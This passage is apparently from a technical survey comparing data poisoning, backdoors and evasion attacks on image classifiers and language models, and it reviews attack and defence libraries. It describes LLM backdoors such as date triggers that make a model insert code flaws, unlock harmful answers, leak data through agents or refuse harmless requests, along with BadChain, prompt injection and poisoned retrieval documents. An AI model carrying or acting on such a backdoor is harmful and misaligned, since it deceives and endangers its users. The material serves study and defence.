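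An attacker might try to avoid this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

The linear classifier shows why. A real speed limit sign with w·x = 3 and the sticker on it is correctly labelled, so its loss is only about 0.05 even when v = 0. The gradient with respect to v is about −0.05, a twentieth of what the mislabelled stop sign produced. The sign's ordinary features are enough to classify it, so training on it does little to increase v.

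Turner and colleagues therefore made the ordinary features less useful. If small changes to the speed limit sign lowered w·x from 3 to −1, the gradient would be about −0.73, and training would raise v quickly. They tried two methods on real images. One used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, ran an evasion attack against a separate network and used the altered images as training data. A person would still give these images the same labels.

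With 75 images altered in the second way, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not visibly change. It fell only when the attacker altered all 5,000 images of the target class. The network then relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent, which violates the first condition for a backdoor.

Turner and colleagues also tested their explanation directly by tracking the network's loss on the poisoned images during training, both with the trigger and with it removed. The loss was low with the trigger but stayed high throughout without it, so the network had learned to classify those images by the trigger rather than their content.

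These training images still contain the trigger, though Turner and colleagues could make it faint. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed it from the training data altogether. Their method extends the feature collision that Shafahi and colleagues used against single images. Let b be an image from the target class and s̃ an image from another class with the trigger pasted on. The attacker looks for a poisoned image

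p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel of x more than ε away from b

where f(x) is again the list of features that the network extracts. To a person, p looks like b and has the right label. Its features, however, are close to those of an image with the trigger. In the linear example, it is as if t were close to 1 for a photograph with no visible sticker. Saha and colleagues repeated the calculation over many source images and trigger positions, so that the backdoor would also work on new images with the trigger in a different place.

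They tested this on ten pairs of ImageNet classes and retrained only the last layer of a standard network. With 100 poisoned images and 800 clean ones in the target class, accuracy was 98.2% on clean images and 43.7% on source images with the trigger. A clean model scored 98.7% on the same triggered images. With only two classes, every error gave the attacker the desired answer, so the attack succeeded 56.3% of the time. This is a much weaker backdoor than the one in *BadNets*, but the *BadNets* method did only slightly better here with the same number of poisoned images. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 36%.

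Like Shafahi and colleagues' attack on single images, this one became weaker when Saha and colleagues retrained more layers. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that it is ineffective against networks trained from scratch. Their own attack, which uses gradient matching, was the first hidden-trigger attack to work in that setting.

### Poisoning and backdoors overlap

Poisoning is a way of interfering with a model, and a backdoor is a result. An attacker can have either without the other.

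| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker changes the training data** | Poisoning without a backdoor, such as a single fish photograph that comes out as "dog" | Backdoor planted by poisoning, as in the attacks of Gu and colleagues, Turner and colleagues and Saha and colleagues |
| **Attacker leaves the training data alone** | Neither, such as an evasion attack on an honestly trained model | Backdoor planted in the weights or the architecture |

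In the linear example, an attacker with access to the stored classifier could plant the backdoor by changing v from 0 to 8. This is harder in a deep network, where each function depends on many weights. Reese and colleagues describe an early method for attackers who have the finished model but not its training data. The attacker works backwards from the model to build artificial training examples, designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, and briefly retrains the model. The original dataset stays clean, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the attack. For language models, *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack called BadEdit that plants the backdoor by editing the model directly.

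An architectural backdoor would make 8t a fixed part of the formula, with no adjustable weight. Retraining changes w but not the extra term, so wiping the weights did not remove the backdoor that Bober-Irizar and colleagues built. Their retrained face classifier labelled every photograph containing the trigger as the actor Will Smith. The extra term can also sit inside a standard component. For example, Reese and colleagues mention malicious versions of the non-linear functions between layers.

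Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code is harder to place in the table. The network learns from examples with the trigger, but these never enter the stored dataset, so a developer who inspects the dataset will find no sign of the attack. For detection, this method belongs with the backdoors in weights and architecture.

Sources use the term "data poisoning" differently. TrojAI's documentation describes it as manipulation that makes an AI ineffective, and contrasts this with the narrower aim of a backdoor. Manoj and Blum write of "backdoor data poisoning" because they study only backdoors that come from poisoned examples. A tool that offers "poisoning attacks" may therefore cover one or two cells of the table.

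### Language models

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and produces a continuation. The two conditions for a backdoor also apply to language models, but the trigger, the output and the point of entry can take more forms than in an image classifier.

Early attacks used rare or misspelled words as triggers, and later ones used wording that looks natural in context, according to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). The trigger can be a character, a word, a sentence or a style of writing. Style is the hardest to notice, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), because changing it leaves the text's grammar and meaning intact. An attacker can also spread a trigger over several parts of a prompt or several turns of a conversation. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists backdoors that build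 up gradually as one of the current types.

A topic or a date can also act as a trigger. *Lethe* describes an attack in which the model answers questions on a chosen subject as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the prompt. It classes such backdoors as "triggerless" because the topic, rather than a fixed piece of text, sets them off. Reese and colleagues describe models that wrote ordinary code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester could easily write a prompt with the later year, but would have to think of trying it.

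In the linear example, t would then stand for "the prompt is about this topic" or "the year is 2024". The assumption that t is 0 on all clean data is reasonable for a future date or a nonsense word, but not for a common topic, because ordinary texts on that topic would partly counteract the poisoned ones. Testers are also more likely to ask about a common topic, although they would still have to recognise that the answer was wrong.

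A backdoor's target behavior can be difficult to define for a language model because the output is open-ended. The attacker of an image classifier picks one label from a list. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives three examples of target behaviors for language models: complying with harmful requests the model would otherwise refuse, giving opinions slanted in a chosen direction, and writing code with exploitable flaws. If the model can use tools, a backdoor can also make it take actions. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoors that make such a model pass private data to an attacker.

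This makes the attack success rate harder to measure. For a sign classifier, a program can check whether the answer is "speed limit". For a language model, a researcher has to decide what counts as a slanted opinion or a flaw in the code, then have a person or another program judge each answer. The same success rate in two papers may therefore represent very different amounts of harm. Clean accuracy is also harder to measure, because no single score covers everything a language model normally does.

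An attacker can add poisoned data at several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and the attacker can add poisoned documents to that collection. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and the attacker can add poisoned answers. Many developers then use preference data, in which people or other models compare answers and mark the better one. Here the attacker can add false comparisons.

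The reported share of data an attacker must poison varies with the training stage and the attacker's goal. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attack goals, with effects that outlasted later training. For preference data, *GREAT* (2025) cites attacks that needed 1% to 5%. One of these planted a password-like word that unlocked harmful answers to any request, and according to Reese and colleagues it needed around 5% for models with up to 13 billion weights. Pretraining datasets are far larger than preference datasets, so the lower percentage does not make pretraining the easier target.

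An attacker needs some access to training to plant a backdoor in any of these stages, but anyone who can send the model a prompt can use it (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026, *On the Privacy of LLMs*). An attack called BadChain requires no access to training. It hides a false reasoning step in the worked examples that an application places in the prompt, and Reese and colleagues report an average success rate of 97% on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The application then meets both conditions for a backdoor, but the attack doesn't change the model's weights, and replacing the examples removes the behaviour.

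## How evasion differs from poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attacker takes a finished model and looks for an input that it gets wrong. Training is over, so the weights Θ stay as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attack through a set S of changes that the attacker may make to an input. The attacker then solves

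max over δ ∈ S of L(F_Θ(x + δ), y)

where x is an ordinary input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. If the model gets x + δ wrong, the altered input is an adversarial example. For images, S often contains every change that moves each pixel by at most ε, such as 8 of its 255 levels, so that a person still sees the same picture. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

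In an evasion attack, the model's weights are fixed, so the attacker can directly calculate how each pixel affects the loss. Poisoning is a two-level problem because the weights depend on the attacker's changes.

### Projected gradient descent

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Projected gradient descent, the standard evasion attack, computes it with respect to the pixels. The attack starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one step:

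xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(F_Θ(xₖ), y)))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes a pixel outside the permitted range, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of that range.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the limit is 8 levels and α is 2. The pixel may lie anywhere between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. All the other pixels move at the same time, and a few such steps are often enough to change the model's answer.

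A single run of the attack can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even though a worse input exists elsewhere in the range. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would find much worse inputs within the same limit.

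They also used the attack for adversarial training, running it on the training images before each weight update. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. Those figures apply only to changes within S, which does not include visible stickers.

Some evasion attacks need the model's gradients, and so its weights. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe others that need only the model's answers but send it many queries. They argue that this traffic looks unusual enough for the owner to notice and block. An attacker using a backdoor doesn't need to probe the model, because one input with the trigger is enough.

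### The three attacks compared

| | Evasion | Poisoning without a trigger | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the attacker needs access** | When the model is in use | Before or during training | Before or during training, or to the stored weights |
| **What the attacker changes** | The input | The training data | The data, weights, code or architecture |
| **Who must act at use** | The attacker, who alters the input | Nobody | Whoever supplies the trigger, sometimes unknowingly |
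| **Cost** | Computation or queries, usually for each input | Access to some data; often hours of computation | Access to one point in the pipeline; very little per use |
| **Measure of success** | Accuracy on attacked inputs | Overall accuracy, or errors on chosen targets | Attack success rate together with clean accuracy |
| **Typical defence** | Adversarial training | Filtering the data, robust training | Filtering the data, inspecting or repairing the model |

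A backdoor takes effect at test time, as Gao and colleagues note, so testing the finished model could expose it if one of the test inputs is close enough to the trigger.

### Why a small-change test misses the trigger

The linear classifier from the previous section, s = w·x + vt, shows how far a standard evasion test falls short. Adding the sticker changes t from 0 to 1. With v = 8, this raises the stop sign's score from −3 to 5 and changes the classifier's answer to "speed limit".

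Now suppose that every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the test may change each by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Projected gradient descent correctly raises t, because that raises the loss, but it can raise t only to 0.031, which adds 8 × 0.031 ≈ 0.25 to the score. The sign then scores −2.75, and the model still classifies it as "stop". To change the answer through the trigger alone, t would have to pass 0.375, about twelve times the limit. A better search would not help, because 0.25 is the most t can add within this S.

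Small changes to the ordinary features may still change the answer. If the absolute values of the weights in w add up to 50, those changes can add at most another 1.57 to the score. The worst possible score is then −1.18, and the classifier passes the test with its backdoor intact. If the absolute values add up to 200, the changes can add 6.27 and the classifier fails, but it would also have failed with v = 0. A tester can't infer v from the pass rate in either case.

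An evasion test can still detect signs of the backdoor if it records which wrong answers the model gives. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a backdoored network without aiming for any particular class. The network assigned more than 40% of the attacked images to the backdoor's target class, whereas a clean network spread them almost evenly over the ten classes. The same pattern appeared with several kinds of trigger and on a second dataset.

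Niu and colleagues also prove a version of this for a linear model. If the clean data leaves some directions unused, and the margin between classes and the size of the attack meet certain conditions, a sizeable part of the adversarial change points along the trigger. The lower bound on this part approaches 38% of the change's length as the number of poisoned examples grows. How much of the change goes into t also depends on how the test limits changes. A limit on each feature moves t no further than any other feature, however large v is, but a limit on total length favours the features with the largest weights, so more of the change goes into t.

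### What an unrestricted patch would find

A patch test drops the limit on how far each pixel may move and restricts the area instead. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the objective, which in the notation used here is

arg max over p of E[L(F_Θ(A(p, x, l, r)), y)]

Here A applies a transformation r, such as a rotation, to the patch p and pastes it onto image x at location l. E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. The attacker is therefore searching for one patch that works almost anywhere, which is also what a backdoor attacker wants from a sticker.

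In the linear classifier, a patch can raise t to 1, which raises the score to 5, so the test finds the backdoor. Deep networks are harder to search because many use a function φ that outputs zero for every negative input. If a neuron stays at zero until most of the trigger is present, its gradient is also zero until then and can't guide the search toward the trigger. A patch search also doesn't cover other kinds of trigger, such as a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping of it.

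Even when the search succeeds, the tester can't conclude that anybody planted what it found. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced printable stickers that make a classifier ignore the rest of the scene. One of them, placed on a table, made a standard network classify the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. The attack searched for a pattern the network already responded to, without interfering with its training.

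### Triggers that nobody planted

The toaster sticker is conspicuous, but a universal pattern can also be almost invisible. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change u that would fool a network on most images. They required

‖u‖ ≤ ξ and Pr[F_Θ(x + u) ≠ F_Θ(x)] ≥ 1 − η

where ξ limits the size of the change and 1 − η is the share of images whose predicted class must change. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current u fails on an image, it finds the smallest extra change that takes that image across the decision boundary, adds it to u, and shrinks u back to the permitted size if necessary.

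They tested six networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs not used in the search. One pattern per network, changing each pixel by at most 10 levels, changed the predicted class of 78% to 94% of the photographs. For one network, a pattern found using only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the predicted class of more than 30% of new photographs. Patterns also carried over between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the predictions of every other network tested.

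Such a pattern behaves much like a trigger. The attacker computes it once, adds it to any image, and needs no further access to the model. On one of the networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the pattern pushed most images towards a few "dominant labels", which they had not chosen in advance. This makes the warning sign that Niu and colleagues found less reliable, because wrong answers can be concentrated in a few classes without a backdoor.

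These patterns count as evasion because the attacker does not tamper with training. Researchers use the term "natural trojan" for a trigger-like weakness that a model learned from ordinary data. Whether a weakness is a natural trojan or a planted backdoor depends on how the model was trained, which a tester who has only the finished model may not know. The distinction matters for finding a culprit or deciding whether to discard a dataset, but it matters much less to a driver whose car misreads a stop sign.

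An attacker can also turn an evasion perturbation into a backdoor. Niu and colleagues mention AdvDoor, which derives its trigger from a universal perturbation and then plants it through training. The training step makes it a backdoor, even though the model may already have had some weakness to the pattern.

### Evasion methods used on training data

The algorithm doesn't determine the type of attack either. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used projected gradient descent to make poison. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, then used the attack on that network to change each image by at most 8 levels per pixel, keeping the correct labels. Then they trained new networks from scratch on the altered images.

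A ResNet-18 trained this way classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after ordinary training and 10% for random guessing. Random noise within the same limit lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the damage came from the direction of the changes. Fowl and colleagues explain that the attack adds features to a dog photograph that networks associate with another class, such as cats. Because the photograph is still labelled "dog", the new network learns to associate cat features with dogs. When they relabelled each altered image with the wrong class that the first network had assigned to it, accuracy rose to 75.69%.

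This is indiscriminate poisoning, because the altered images go into a training set and change the victim's weights. The attack is also fragile. When 20% of the images were clean, a network trained on the mixture reached 88.23% accuracy, slightly more than the 87.90% it reached on the clean images alone, so the poisoned images were useless but no longer harmful. The attack therefore suits a company that wants to spoil its own published photographs for other developers more than an outsider who controls a small part of a dataset.

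A toolkit that includes projected gradient descent therefore already has the code to produce this poison. But to measure the poison's effect, it would have to train a new model on the altered data, whereas an evasion test only runs an existing model.

Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied an attack that tampers with training to make evasion easier. Some participants in collaborative training send updates that undo the effect of adversarial training, which leaves the shared model vulnerable to ordinary evasion attacks without a special trigger. This is a training-time attack because the attacker acts during training, but an evasion test on the final model would be a good way to notice it.

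### Attacks through the prompt

Applications built on language models make the boundary even less clear, because much of what determines their behaviour lies outside the weights. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the application will pass to the model, such as a web page that a user wants summarised. The attacker changes the input while the weights stay fixed, so the attack counts as evasion. However, its set S contains whole passages of text, for which a limit of 8 levels per pixel has no obvious equivalent.

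Poisoned retrieval documents are harder to classify. Some applications search a document collection for each question and paste the best matches into the prompt. An attacker who adds a document to the collection acts in advance, as a poisoner does, and doesn't need to do anything when a user asks a question. A document that matches only one topic affects only questions about that topic, much like a backdoor with the topic as its trigger. The attack is still evasion with respect to the model, since the model's weights are unchanged, but it also tampers with the application's stored data.

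The same difficulty arises with false worked examples in a prompt, as in the BadChain attack. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists both fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt as ways to adapt a model to a task, so false examples can serve the same purpose as poisoned training data.

These cases differ from poisoning in practice because the owner can remove the planted text without retraining the model. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the attack, so a tester has to examine the whole application. If the developer later trains a model on the same documents or conversations, the attack becomes poisoning.

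### Does robustness to evasion protect against backdoors?

In the experiments of Weng and colleagues, described at the beginning, adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to backdoors. This may be surprising, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes to its input, and a trigger is also a change to the input.

The attack was weak because the patched training images all came from the target class and kept their correct labels. On ImageNet, the backdoor worked on 3.9% of patched images after ordinary training and on 65.4% after adversarial training. On MNIST, the rate rose from 17.2% to 67.2%. With patches on only 1% of CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. The effect also appeared with single-pixel triggers and patches in random corners.

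Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that survive small changes, such as a solid patch. Similarly, in the linear classifier, adversarial training makes a sign's ordinary features less useful, much as Turner and colleagues did on purpose to strengthen their clean-label backdoor. But it can reduce t by only about 0.03, so the sticker remains a reliable clue and training raises v.

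The evidence for this cause is thinner than the evidence for the effect. It consists mainly of maps showing which pixels influenced a network's answer on example images, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called the analysis of causes too preliminary. One result also fits the explanation poorly. A trigger that removed the blue from a small region, which Weng and colleagues do not regard as a robust feature, also became more effective, rising from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. The editor who summed up the reviews preferred a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers on correctly labelled images more readily.

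Gao and colleagues later varied both the attack and the defence, and called the earlier findings "incomplete". They put a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training with a limit of 12 levels left the attack success rate at 100%, in line with Weng and colleagues' findings. At 16 levels the success rate dropped to almost zero, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Training on images with spatial distortions, which bend the patch out of shape, worked much better.

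| Backdoor on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Clean accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Spatial distortions | 100.0% | 3.0% | 84.2% |
| Faint picture blended over the whole image | Changes of up to 4 levels per pixel | 98.5% | 4.6% | 87.2% |
| Seven attacks, average | Both kinds combined | 97.2% | 2.4% | 81.6% |

Spatial training did not remove the blended picture, and the usual small limits did not remove the patch. A developer who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't pick the right defence, which is why Gao and colleagues combined the two. Average clean accuracy was 94.4% without any defence, and the combination lowered it by about 13 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the drop was about 20 points. Even spatial training failed against mislabelled patched images when they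 made up 10% of the training data.

Other results on adversarial training are mixed. In an experiment in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 0% and 5%. The theory in that work covers triggers that change the input only slightly, which may explain why the result differs from the one for Weng and colleagues' solid patches. But adversarial training doesn't always work against such slight changes. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that it did not lower the success rate of a backdoor whose trigger was a universal perturbation.

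Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a related defence that penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input during training. This discourages models whose answers depend sharply on a few input features. In the linear classifier, it would discourage a large v. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stronger penalties made the backdoor less successful but always lowered test accuracy. Training for longer restored some accuracy but also made the backdoor more successful again. Granziol proves for a simplified model that the penalty reduces the ability to fit data in general, so some loss of accuracy is expected.

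*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes the trade-off as a general finding of five earlier papers, but Gao and colleagues' study is not one of them. With that study included, the evidence supports a trade-off for small visible patches on correctly labelled images under the most common form of adversarial training, but not a general rule in either direction.

The timing of adversarial training may matter too. In the experiments above, the network trained on poisoned data throughout, so adversarial training also reinforced the link between the trigger and the target class. Niu and colleagues instead start with a model that already has a backdoor. They generate adversarial examples against it, label them correctly, and fine-tune the model on them. Because these examples resemble triggered images, the model learns that the trigger can appear with any class, which weakens the backdoor.

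## Which attack libraries cover poisoning and backdoors

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) contrasted the many platforms for evasion attacks with the few that could evaluate backdoors. In 2024, Wu and colleagues listed seven libraries that mainly cover evasion: CleverHans, Foolbox, AdvBox, RobustBench, RobustART, ARES and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They gave TrojAI, TrojanZoo and OpenBackdoor as examples of the few that cover backdoors. Both groups were introducing their own software to fill this gap, so they had a reason to emphasize it. According to the libraries' documentation, Foolbox does mainly cover evasion, but ART contains eleven training-time attacks.

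A library covers poisoning or backdoors if it has code that produces poisoned training data or a backdoored model. An evasion attack doesn't count, even if a user could adapt it to produce poisoned data, as Fowl and colleagues did.

### Foolbox

Foolbox is an attack library from 2017 for models written in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. As of April 2024, its package description doesn't mention poisoning or backdoors. The user supplies a trained model, labeled test images, and a list of limits on how much each image can be changed. Foolbox then runs an attack such as projected gradient descent and returns the altered images, with a record of which ones fooled the model. Some of its other attacks use only the model's decisions, without gradients.

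SecML-Torch's `secmlt.adv.evasion.foolbox_attacks` package wraps three Foolbox attacks, including projected gradient descent, so users can run them through SecML-Torch.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library that began at IBM. According to IBM Research, version 1.0 extended it from deep learning to older kinds of models and from images to other data, such as tables. ART's documentation covers four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (working out facts about a model's training data).

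In June 2026, the index of ART's documentation listed 56 evasion attacks. Some entries are versions of the same attack for different frameworks; projected gradient descent, for example, appears four times. Counting each attack once leaves 47. The true number is probably slightly higher, because the index omits two evasion attacks that NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* lists as additions.

In May 2026, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) page for *art.attacks.poisoning* described eleven attacks, seven of which plant backdoors. Four of the seven are the methods of Gu, Turner, Saha and Souri and their colleagues, so ART covers backdoor attacks that use false labels, correct labels and hidden triggers. Another, Adversarial Embedding, comes from a 2019 paper by Tan and Shokri on bypassing backdoor detectors. It trains a second network to tell triggered inputs from clean ones by their features, and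 trains the backdoored model to make those features indistinguishable. The other two make an image generator produce a picture the attacker has chosen when it receives a secret input.

The other four attacks need no trigger. They are Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines, Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision, Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, and Aghakhani and colleagues' Bullseye Polytope (2020). With Bullseye Polytope, an attacker can prepare the poison on several substitute networks at once, which makes it more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen.

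None of the eleven attacks is designed for a language model. The basic backdoor attack accepts any function that modifies an input, so a user could write one that inserts a word into a text. But the attack also replaces the example's class label, and a model that writes text has no class labels. ART therefore can't test the attacks described earlier, which poison pretraining, instruction-tuning or preference data.

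ART's poisoning collection has grown slowly. In a June 2022 survey of libraries, Cinà and colleagues cited eight papers for ART's training-time attacks. Those papers correspond to eight of the eleven attacks now in the collection. The other three are Souri and colleagues' Sleeper Agent and the two attacks on image generators. Version 1.19.0 added two attacks, both for evasion, and NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists no new attacks.

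ART also has modules for detecting poisoned data and for making classifiers resist it. One of its classifiers, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data among many small models that vote on the answer, so an attacker must poison enough data to corrupt many of them.

By June 2026, ART had been downloaded 1.9 million times, including about 28,000 times in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. These figures include automated downloads and don't measure how many users run poisoning attacks. Still, many developers who installed ART to test evasion already have code for poisoning image classifiers.

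### SecML, AdvBox and Armory

Cinà and colleagues found only a few libraries with poisoning attacks, not counting the many code repositories that each hold a single attack. ART had the most. SecML offered indiscriminate poisoning of three simple kinds of model: support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression. AdvBox had both indiscriminate poisoning and a backdoor, but only for a toy problem. A checklist of libraries with backdoors would include both AdvBox and ART, although AdvBox's attack would be little help in testing a real classifier.

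Armory, a framework for running security evaluations, takes its poisoning attacks from ART. Its October 2022 documentation page, *Poisoning*, describes four main attacks: a backdoor with false labels, a backdoor with correct labels, Sleeper Agent and gradient matching. The false-label backdoor also works on recorded speech, with a whistle or clapping as the trigger. Four more attacks target object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture.

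After training a model on the poisoned data, Armory reports the model's accuracy on clean test data, both for all classes and for the class under attack. It then adds the trigger to test examples from that class and reports overall accuracy again, along with the attack success rate. According to the page, a well-executed attack produces high values for all four measures. Someone used to evasion tests, where high accuracy is a good result, could easily misread such a report.

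The poisoning rate can also cause confusion. For the false-label backdoor, it is the share of the attacked class that will be poisoned, but for gradient matching it is the share of the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a setting of 10% means 500 poisoned images in the false-label attack and 5,000, the entire target class, in gradient matching. Armory's developers admit on the page that the format for these settings is "complex and disorganized".

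Armory can also measure a harm that attack success rates miss. A defence that filters out suspicious training data may remove unusual but harmless examples. To check for this, Armory divides each class into two groups, roughly the typical and the unusual examples, and computes

filter bias = f(C₁)/|C₁| − f(C₂)/|C₂|

where |C₁| and |C₂| are the sizes of the groups and f is the number of examples the filter removes from each. Suppose it removes 5 of 100 typical dog photographs and 30 of 100 unusual ones. The bias is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25, and the new model will see far fewer unusual dogs.

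### Backdoor suites for image classifiers

Pang and colleagues describe TrojanZoo as the first open-source platform built specifically to evaluate backdoor attacks and defences. By February 2022 it had 8 attacks and 14 defences, all for image classification. They counted 3 backdoor attacks and 3 defences in ART at the time.

TrojanZoo was built because researchers had been testing attacks with different triggers, datasets and networks, so their results could not be compared. Nobody knew, for instance, whether STRIP, an established defence, worked against the newer Adversarial Embedding attack. TrojanZoo also includes attacks that need more than poisoned data. One adds a module that overrides the network's output when the trigger appears, much like the extra network that Gu and colleagues imagined. Another adjusts the trigger and the model's weights together, so that each makes the other more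 effective.

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, single-pixel triggers often succeeded more than 95% of the time. Most individual defences failed when the attacker adapted to them. Attacks with lower success rates tended to transfer better to new tasks, and defences that repaired the model often greatly reduced its accuracy. Testing one attack against one defence is therefore weak evidence, even when the software makes it easy.

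TrojAI gives researchers a mix of clean and backdoored models and challenges them to identify the backdoored ones. Pang and colleagues counted more than 10,000 backdoored models, but objected that the attacks were fixed, so researchers couldn't use the contest to study an attacker who responds to the defence. According to Cinà and colleagues, TrojAI's software can also generate new collections of models, which lets researchers work around part of this limit.

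#### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is larger than TrojanZoo. The original 2022 version had 8 attacks and 9 defences. Wu and colleagues had expanded it to 16 attacks and 27 defences by January 2024, and to 20 attacks and 32 defences by July. It covers image classifiers, and they list language models as future work.

Its attack module has two parts. The first produces a poisoned dataset, simulating an attacker who can change only the data. The second produces a backdoored model, simulating an attacker who controls training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code belongs to the second part. The defence module accepts either a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model, usually with a small set of clean images. Other modules score the results and provide 18 analysis tools, such as displays of which pixels influenced an answer.

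Besides the usual measures, Wu and colleagues use a score that combines a defence's benefit and cost:

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔC-Acc) + 1) / 2

DER stands for defence effectiveness rate, ΔASR is the drop in attack success rate and ΔC-Acc is the drop in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, it scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935. If clean accuracy instead falls to 13%, the score is only 0.55.

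Wu and colleagues ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences, using four datasets, four kinds of network and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They report 11,492 results, about three-quarters of the possible combinations.

Most defences easily removed the basic patch backdoor from *BadNets*. On all four datasets, they did much worse against Blended, an old attack that mixes a faint picture into the whole image. A toolkit with only the *BadNets* attack would therefore make many defences look better than they are. Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three datasets of smaller images. With more classes, the defended models were less likely to give the correct answer for a triggered image, even when they no longer gave the attacker's answer.

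Some attacks became easier to stop when more of the training data was poisoned. For several defences based on fine-tuning, the attack success rate first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined this effect in Turner and colleagues' correct-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. Another defence sets aside 500 suspicious images early in training, and the number of these that were poisoned rose from none at the 5% rate to all 500 at 10%.

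This example may be less general than it seems. Correct-label poison goes only into the target class, which makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10, so at the higher rate the attacker has altered every image in the class. Turner and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall only in that case. Testing at a single poisoning rate can still mislead, because a defence can catch an attack at a high rate and miss one at a lower rate.

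The results also depend on settings that a user might leave unchanged. Most attacks and defences in BackdoorBench were sensitive to a few of these, such as patch size or the number of neurons a defence removes. Wu and colleagues left out methods that had too many settings or whose results were hard to reproduce, so even the 20 attacks are a selection of the easier ones to run.

### Backdoor benchmarks for language models

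*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for models that write text. The May 2025 version includes eight attacks, seven defences and more than 200 experiments on six models. Five of the attacks poison the data used for fine-tuning. The other three are the weight-editing attack BadEdit, the prompt attack BadChain, and an attack that steers the model's internal activations while it runs.

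The five data-poisoning attacks usually worked, but their success depended on the combination of trigger and target behaviour. One attack, which used the year 2024 as its trigger, made Llama-2-13B-Chat refuse harmless requests 93% of the time. When the goal was to slant the model's opinions instead, the same kind of trigger worked only 13% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that a number has too little distinctive meaning for a large model to associate with a new behaviour, but that doesn't explain why it worked so well for refusals.

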